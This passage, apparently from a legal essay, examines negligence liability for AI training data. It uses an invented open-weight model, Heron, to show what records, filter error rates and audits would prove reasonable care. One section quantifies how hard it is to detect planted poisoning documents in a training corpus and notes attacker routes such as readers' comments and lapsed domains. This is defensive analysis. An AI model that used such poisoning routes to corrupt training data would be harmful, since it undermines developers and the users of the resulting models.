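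Kahana bases the underlying liability on negligent entrustment, which usually applies when someone gives a dangerous thing to a person likely to misuse it, such as a car owner who lends the car to a drunk friend. He argues that a developer who trains on an unfiltered crawl has "entrusted a computational process with data" that will predictably cause harm. But a training process isn't a person, and the developer keeps control of it. The developer has used dangerous material itself, which ordinary negligence already covers. Entrustment would fit better if a company gave a model full of weapons knowledge to a customer it had reason to distrust. Ramakrishnan mentions careless entrustment of dangerous models among the harms that negligence can cover and more specialised rules may miss.

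The larger problem is that nobody seems to have shown that the controls work. Kahana calls them specific and auditable, meaning that an auditor can check whether a developer followed them. He cites no experiment in which they reduced harm, and no regulator or standards body that has adopted the framework. Some of the evidence is discouraging, since poisoned data is hard to find in a large corpus and knowledge suppressed after pretraining is often easy to restore. Checking images against hashes of known abuse images and filtering out weapons knowledge both have better evidence behind them, but he lists neither.

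Kahana also thinks courts could treat a breach of the framework as negligence per se, but that doctrine normally requires a statute or regulation. A state court's presumption also could not stop the FTC from ordering a company to delete a model, though he proposes the safe harbour partly to prevent such orders. Congress or the FTC would have to agree to that protection. A legislature could still use the idea if it chose controls whose effects have been measured, let plaintiffs challenge whether those controls are adequate, and kept the list of controls up to date. The records that developers would have to keep might be valuable even without the presumption.

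### The English question of duty

In many cases, English judges may never get to the question of the standard of care. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel backed by the Ministry of Justice, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which sets out how existing law would probably apply to accidental harm. It does not bind the courts, but the panel's chair, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is a leading judge.

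The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies and negligence law to govern most of the rest. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thinks the developer of a narrow tool, such as software that reads medical scans, may owe patients a duty of care. The developer of a foundation model is unlikely to owe one for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. Such a model has so many uses that a claimant may struggle to show that the developer should have foreseen the one that caused the injury.

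Kahana draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that anybody who trained a general model in 2024 knew people would use it for medical, legal and financial questions. He seems right about such common uses, but the taskforce's view is more persuasive for unusual ones, such as a factory connecting a chatbot to a machine that the chatbot's developer has never heard of. As in America, a developer that has tested its model for a particular danger can hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

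Deliberate misuse raises a further obstacle, because English law rarely makes anyone responsible for a stranger's wrongdoing. There is an exception for those who create a "source of danger", and the taskforce thinks it "not impossible" that a court would apply this to a developer who released a model without suitable safeguards, knowing what it could do if misused. It expects such cases to be rare, and compares the developer to a knife manufacturer. A&O Shearman replies that misuse of an AI model could have far more serious and widespread consequences than misuse of a knife. The firm also cites a 2021 case in which the Court of Appeal allowed a claim to proceed against a company that had sold a ship for scrap knowing that workers in Bangladesh would probably dismantle it in dangerous conditions. A developer who knowingly leaves weapons research in an open-weight model's training data is more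 like that seller than like a knife manufacturer, although the workers were a much smaller and more identifiable group than the people a pathogen might infect.

The taskforce also expects developers to face more liability as their systems act more independently, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. The taskforce adds that an English court can draw inferences in the claimant's favour if a defendant's failure to keep records has left the cause of an injury uncertain, which partly answers Ramakrishnan's worry about companies that avoid creating evidence. Strict liability offers English claimants little help, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only as part of a physical product. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, is reviewing how the Act treats software.

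### California's vetoed duty

A legislature can decide directly whether a duty of care exists. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or comparably grave harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, the same month he signed AB 2013.

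Under the bill, each developer would have written its own safety protocol. To decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how good the protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. No single factor would have been conclusive. So developers would have proposed the standard, and a judge could have rejected it, much as Hand held that courts could reject an industry's custom. The bill did not say which data to remove.

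The bill would have given injured people little direct help. The attorney general would have enforced it. A plaintiff arguing negligence per se would have gained little from it, because a statute requiring "reasonable care" leaves the court to weigh the same risks and costs as before. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and a developer that trained on public web pages would have relied heavily on that exclusion.

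Newsom objected that the bill chose models by their size and cost, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Biology models support his objection. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each unit of data, so the larger version of Evo 2 needed roughly

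6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴

operations, or about a 45th of the threshold. Its developers could have included every human virus in its training data without owing the statutory duty.

In 2025 California passed SB 53 instead. As Ramakrishnan notes, its preamble says that public safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the law itself requires them to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. He also mentions a federal proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users and let the FTC write the detailed rules. A duty owed only to users would not protect a bystander who caught a disease that someone else designed with a model's help.

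### Training on an unfiltered web crawl

Suppose a company finishes training a large open-weight language model in December 2026. The training data is a web crawl from which the company removed only duplicates. The model later gives dangerous help to a user, who injures a stranger.

| Proposal | Who sets the standard | How it would treat the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pasquale | Courts, using regulators' standards | Careless if the company should have known that the data was faulty for the model's likely uses; punitive damages if it had ignored earlier harm |
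| Choi, for now | Nobody, since fault is irrelevant | The company pays for harm the model causes, filtered or not |
| Choi's malpractice standard | Other AI developers | Acceptable if a recognised group of them trains the same way |
| Ramakrishnan | Juries, with regulators acting beforehand | Careless if filtering would have prevented more harm than it cost, counting benefits to the public |
| Kahana | The authors of the framework | Careless without the listed controls |
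| UK taskforce | Judges, who first decide whether a duty exists | Often no duty, unless the use was foreseeable and the company had created a source of danger |
| SB 1047 | The legislature, with courts judging each developer's protocol | A breach only if the model was large enough and the risk was catastrophic and unreasonable |

If the stranger also sued the organisation that published the crawl, the claim would usually fail, because a general archive would rarely meet Soh's conditions for a duty of care.

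The company's best argument under most of these proposals is that its competitors also start from web crawls. Kahana answers that it is careless to use the crawl without any controls, and I think a jury would agree. The jury would be less likely to accept his further claim that a developer with documented provenance, anomaly detection and a quality review is not negligent, because that developer could still have left every weapons paper in the training data.

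The date of the decision would matter too. In 2020 nobody had published an experiment showing that a developer could filter weapons knowledge out of a language model cheaply and with little loss of general ability, so a jury might well have excused a company that didn't try. By the end of 2026, O'Brien and colleagues' method had been public for more than a year. A jury applying the reasonable care standard could take that into account at once. Under the malpractice standard, the company could keep using the unfiltered crawl as long as enough respected developers did the same to count as a recognised minority.

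## What evidence would show reasonable care

Suppose a company trains an open-weight language model called Heron on 100 million documents, about 300 billion tokens, from web crawls and scientific collections. It settles the corpus in March 2027 and releases the model, which has 10 billion parameters, in June. In 2029 a man with little scientific training uses Heron's advice to make a toxin and poisons his neighbour. She survives and sues the company for leaving dangerous chemistry in the training data. The trial starts in 2031, when most of the people who built the corpus work somewhere else. (Heron and all the figures about it are invented.)

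The neighbour has to prove that the company was careless, but the company will need more than its former employees' memories to answer her expert witness. No federal standard defines careful curation. In *Negligence & AI*, Och (2026) expects courts to assemble a standard from industry practice, voluntary frameworks, expert testimony and the defendant's own policies.

### The risk assessment and the manifest

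The company's file should start with a risk assessment written before the engineers chose their filter. Heron's safety team listed the dangers the corpus might create, including help with toxins. For each danger, it recorded who might be hurt, which precautions were available, what they would cost, and why the company adopted or rejected them. The company decided against deleting all toxicology material because hospitals wanted to use Heron, and against token-level filtering because nobody had published a test on a model of Heron's size. A jury can then see that the company made the comparison in Hand's formula, even if its estimates were rough.

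Kierans and colleagues also want developers to record such trade-offs and the reasons for them. They cite research which found that, before the Fukushima disaster, people in Japan's nuclear industry followed formal procedures while "strategic overlooking" of awkward facts left critical safety problems in place. If a developer copied an earlier model's risk assessment and changed only the date, a jury would get the impression that it too had followed procedure while overlooking problems.

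The assessment also proves that the company foresaw the misuse of toxins. But omitting the danger from the assessment would gain the company little. Och says that courts often ask whether a defendant should have anticipated the general category of risk, and the neighbour could use published research to prove that the company should have.

The next piece of evidence is the manifest, a list with one line for every document. Each line gives the document's source, download date, licence, cleaning steps and cryptographic hash. A hash in a common format takes 32 bytes, so the hashes for all 100 million documents fill only 3.2 gigabytes. The company should also keep the corpus itself, which fits on one large hard drive, because an expert can't read a document from its hash.

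On the day it finalizes the corpus, the company can compute a hash of the whole manifest and leave the hash with an outsider, such as a law firm. If the manifest's hash still matches later, that would prove the manifest existed by that day and has not been altered since, but not that it was accurate.

### Datasheets for datasets

The best-known published format for such records is the datasheet. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply each component with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Its questions cover a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. LAION's staff would have had to answer no to the question of whether anyone guarantees that the outside resources a dataset relies on, such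 as web links, will stay the same.

Gebru and colleagues tested drafts of their questions about datasets on product teams at two large technology companies. The teams tended to skip a separate section on law and ethics, so the researchers moved those questions to the relevant stages of the work. After advice from outside lawyers, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the underlying facts instead. Those facts are what a court needs from engineers, since it will draw its own legal conclusions.

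A datasheet can't replace the rest of the file. Gebru and colleagues did not intend it to track provenance or versions, or to prove what a dataset contains. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) notes that the datasheet's maintenance questions do not specifically cover security. The format can still be useful, as the datasheet for *The German Commons* (2025), a corpus of 154 billion tokens, shows. The corpus's makers list their cleaning steps, from language detection to the removal of personal information, and publish the code. They don't supply the raw data, because the original sources remain online. A company preparing for a lawsuit should not rely on sources staying online, since they can change or disappear before the trial.

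Many datasets now have some documentation, but few have enough to help a court. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) found that 71.1 per cent of roughly a million datasets on Hugging Face had a card, the site's standard description page. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) had found cards for only about 28 per cent of 6,758 datasets, but the 2026 figure includes cards with no meaningful content. *Regulatory compliance-readiness in the AI Supply Chain* (Kapitsaki, 2026) examined 11,682 datasets that had cards and at least 500 downloads. According to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, only 3.47 per cent of these described their source data.

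*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) reports that every recommended section of the documentation was complete for 86 per cent of the 100 most downloaded datasets. But the researchers identified sections by their titles, so the figure shows little about what people wrote in them.

Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, read the pages of 100 popular datasets on four websites. Only 39 per cent described how the creators had sampled, cleaned or labelled the data, 19 per cent gave the dates of collection, and none explained what happened to older versions. People mostly supplied what a site's form requested. Every dataset on two of the sites had licence terms, compared with fewer than half on Hugging Face. A company can likewise get documentation by making a form compulsory, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic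 AI* (2026) recommends that a registry admit no training dataset without a datasheet.

Datasets used for training are not much better documented. Sivizaca Conde, Rößler-von Saß and colleagues (2026), in *The Operationalization Gap*, audited 29,000 dataset descriptions and found that complete provenance records were "exceptionally rare" overall and still uncommon among datasets linked to trained models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) found that only 39 per cent of automatically generated lists of models' components contained any information about datasets.

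Large developers publish little about their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average of 41 points out of 100 for openness, down from 58 a year earlier, though both the questions and the list of companies had changed. Training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. IBM scored 95, so secrecy is at least partly a choice. The scores measure only what companies disclose, so a company with a low score may still keep excellent records.

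A defendant without a datasheet could truthfully say that most dataset publishers don't have one either. Under *The T.J. Hooper* that is a weak excuse, because the format has been public since 2018 and costs little to use. It would be weaker still if a standards body adopted a template. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) mentions a proposed draft standard from September 2025 that contains one.

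### Misses and false alarms

The company should record its filter in enough detail for an outsider to rerun it, including the word list, the classifier's version, the score at which it removes a document, and the order of the steps. The company also has to measure how often the filter misses a dangerous document or removes a harmless one. For Heron, chemists labelled random samples of real documents from the crawl without knowing whether the filter had removed them.

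| What the filter did | Documents | Sample | Dangerous in sample | Estimated dangerous in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 1 million | 1,000 | 90 | About 90,000 |
| Kept | 99 million | 3,000 | 0 | Between 0 and 99,000 |

The filter removed about 910,000 harmless documents, less than 1 per cent of the corpus. The chemists found no misses at all, which sounds excellent, but the sample was too small to prove much. If a fraction p of the kept documents is dangerous, the chance that n random documents are all harmless is

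(1 − p)ⁿ

That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So after a clean sample of n documents, the company can say with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 3 in n are dangerous. With 3,000 documents, the limit is 1 in 1,000, which leaves room for 99,000 dangerous documents among the 99 million. The share that the filter caught might then be as low as

90,000 / (90,000 + 99,000) ≈ 48 per cent

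To support the claim that the filter catches at least 90 per cent, the company would have to show that it missed no more than 10,000 documents, or 1 in 9,900 of those kept. The chemists would have to read about 29,700 of them and find none that the filter should have removed. At four minutes each, that would take roughly 2,000 hours, or a year's work for one person.

A small company could reasonably look for a cheaper method. The dangerous documents that the classifier misses probably score mostly just below the removal threshold, so chemists could read more documents in that range and fewer of the rest. The company could also add known dangerous documents to the crawl and count how many the filter catches. This second test depends on choosing those documents well, and a poor choice may be what went wrong in Anthropic's tests of its classifiers.

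### What a clean sample proves about poisoning

Reading random documents is nearly useless against deliberate poisoning. Suppose somebody has planted 250 documents, the number that worked in the gibberish experiments, among Heron's 100 million. For a 95 per cent chance of drawing even one of them, reviewers need a sample of about

3 / (250 / 100,000,000) = 1.2 million documents

Forty people would need a year to read 1.2 million documents at four minutes each. They would also have to recognise the planted document when they saw it. If they recognised only half of such documents, they would need to read 2.4 million.

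Suppose the company announces that experts read 10,000 random documents and found no sign of poisoning. The chance that their sample included any of the 250 poisoned documents is only about 2.5 per cent. By the 3/n rule, the corpus could still contain 30,000 poisoned documents, 120 times as many as the attacker planted.

A claim to have checked a corpus means little without the sample size, how the company drew the sample and what the reviewers could recognise. The company could truthfully say it has ruled out poisoning of more than 3 documents in 10,000, provided its reviewers would have recognised the poisoning. If it said instead that its data was free of poison, it would be making a promise it could not keep, and a plaintiff could quote it to the jury.

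Reviewers can read fewer pages if they know where to look. In the sample that Graf and colleagues took, 3.4 per cent of documents had readers' comments. If the same is true of Heron's documents and the attacker used only comments, reviewers could limit their search to those 3.4 million pages and would need to read about 41,000. They would completely miss an attacker who had bought lapsed web domains instead.

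Where software can compare every file with a list, as with known abuse images, the company doesn't need to check only a sample. Its record should give the date and version of the list, the matching threshold and the number of files the software couldn't read.

### A twin without the filter

Filter error rates don't show how much safer the filter made the model. For that, the company needs an unfiltered twin like those in the experiments on weapons knowledge. By the usual rule of thumb, training Heron takes

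6 × 10 billion × 300 billion = 1.8 × 10²²

operations. A modern chip that manages 400 trillion useful operations a second would need 12,500 hours, which costs $37,500 at $3 an hour. The company can therefore afford a full-sized twin, as long as it keeps the twin secure.

The staff should write down their test questions before they see any results, so that nobody can accuse them of choosing flattering ones. If the unfiltered model gives usable answers to 40 of 200 questions about toxins and Heron to only 6, while their scores in ordinary chemistry are almost equal, the filter has removed 85 per cent of the dangerous answers with little loss of useful knowledge. Because Heron is open-weight, the company should repeat the test after fine-tuning both models on chemistry papers.

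The neighbour can also use these records. If she claims that a stricter filter would have prevented her injury, her expert can apply one to the preserved corpus, train a third model for another $37,500 and ask it the poisoner's questions. The developer of a much larger model would have to use smaller twins, and should train pairs of several sizes because filtering had a larger effect on larger models in the protein experiments.

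### Exceptions and faults found after release

Every filter has exceptions, and a plaintiff will look for them first. In February 2027 a manager exempted a set of poison-control manuals from Heron's filter because doctors need them to treat patients. The log lists the manager's name, the date, the reason, the number of documents and the name of the chemist who approved the decision. Without that entry, a court would wrongly assume that the filter's error rates applied to the manuals, which never went through it.

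The log also helps the company show that it followed its own policies. Och warns that plaintiffs can present a company's internal policy as a duty it set for itself and failed to meet. Keeping the manuals would look like a breach if Heron's policy was to remove all hazardous chemistry, but like a considered decision if the policy required a chemist to approve each exception in writing. She advises companies to adopt realistic policies that they can show they follow.

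The last part of the file is a plan for handling faults found after release. Somebody has to receive outside reports, decide how serious they are and have the authority to act. The company can't recall copies of Heron, but it can stop offering the faulty version, publish a corrected one and tell users why they should switch. If a researcher reported in 2028 that the filter had missed a whole collection of toxin papers, the neighbour would want to know how long the company kept distributing the model after that.

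### Discovery and missing records

The neighbour can demand any relevant document that isn't privileged, if the request is proportionate to the case. That includes engineers' emails and chat messages as well as the formal file. A message complaining that nobody had read the missed documents could outweigh a well-written datasheet. The company might be able to withhold its risk assessment if it was a confidential request for legal advice, but it generally couldn't then show the jury only the favourable parts.

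A court may exclude a file that a company writes mainly for litigation. Under the hearsay rule, a party usually can't rely on its own earlier statements, but there is an exception for business records that it makes routinely, at about the time of the events. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railroad wanted to use an engine driver's statement about a crossing accident after the driver had died. The Supreme Court excluded the statement because the main use of such reports was "in litigating, not in railroading". The company's filter log should qualify for the exception if its engineers kept it as they worked, but a summary that its lawyers commissioned after the poisoning probably would not. The hearsay rule doesn't stop the neighbour from using the company's own statements against it.

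Once the company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant records. If it then loses electronic records through carelessness and can't replace them, a federal judge may order measures to repair the harm to the neighbour's case, such as letting her tell the jury about the loss. The judge may also tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to the company, but only if the company meant to deprive her of them. Some state courts are harsher on careless loss.

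Deleting data can look bad in court even when the reason was innocent. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, imagine a lawyer telling a jury that OpenAI trained on a pirated library, gave it a blander name and deleted it when the headlines got worse. In their account, no court has found this, but a defendant would much rather produce a dated deletion policy than argue about its motives. Where the law requires deletion, as it generally does for abuse images, the company should keep the hashes, the addresses and a record of its report.

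These rules punish the loss of records, not the failure to make them, so they add to the existing disincentive to investigate.

### Experts, hindsight and later repairs

Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), federal judges have had to decide whether an expert's method is reliable before the jury hears the expert's opinion. They consider whether anyone can test the method, how often it gives wrong results, and whether other specialists have reviewed and accepted it. The neighbour could challenge an expert who calls Heron's filter "industry standard" without giving any error rates. The neighbour's own expert faces the same test, and could fail it by claiming, without having trained a model to check, that a better filter would have worked.

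Jurors in 2031 will know about the poisoning and perhaps about much better filters, but they have to judge the company by what a careful developer would have known when it acted. A dated list in the risk assessment of the methods the staff considered would help them do this. Dates after March 2027 also matter, because the company could have delayed the release in June or stopped offering the model later. Och points out that something unforeseeable in one year may be foreseeable in the next.

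Suppose the company retrains Heron with a stricter filter after the poisoning. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the neighbour can't use that change to prove that the company was negligent or that the original design was defective. The rule exists partly so that defendants aren't afraid to make repairs. But if the company claims that a stricter filter was impossible, she can use the new one to show that it was feasible. The rule covers only changes made after her injury, so it wouldn't protect an improved version released in 2028. Many courts also admit a company's investigation of an accident even when they exclude the repair that followed. California does not apply its version of the rule to strict product liability claims, following a 1974 decision of its supreme court.

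### What an auditor can verify

An outside auditor could confirm much of Heron's file before anybody was hurt. The auditor could recompute the hashes, rerun the filter on a random sample, have other chemists label the same documents, and ask the people named in the log whether they approved the exceptions. Confirming that the manifest is complete would be harder, because nobody can read a list of training files from a model's weights. To check this, the auditor could repeat a short stretch of training from a saved copy and see whether the weights come out nearly the same. No audit could establish that the corpus was free of poison, since an auditor's sample has the same limits as the company's.

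Illinois will be the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the comparable laws in California and New York don't require them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the requirement from 1 January 2028 to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each company must hire an auditor every year and provide all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though it may require the auditor to read them on its premises. The company and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company still chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor some reason to be lenient.

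Under the Illinois General Assembly's audit provisions, the auditor checks whether the company has published the required safety documents and followed its own framework for catastrophic risks. The provisions don't mention training data, so they don't require anyone to examine it unless the company's framework covers it. If the company promises in its framework to filter out weapons research, for example, the auditor should check whether it did.

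Heron would be exempt because it used less than one 5,000th of the computing threshold. The neighbour's injury would also fall outside the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form elsewhere, as most toxicology papers are.

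For a company that the Act does cover, the audit could matter in a later negligence case. The Act gives injured people no right to sue over a violation, but it leaves their other legal rights intact. The company must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so a plaintiff could request it in discovery, even though the state's unredacted copy is exempt from freedom-of-information requests. If the auditor had reported that the company skipped its promised filter, the company could hardly claim that it didn't know.
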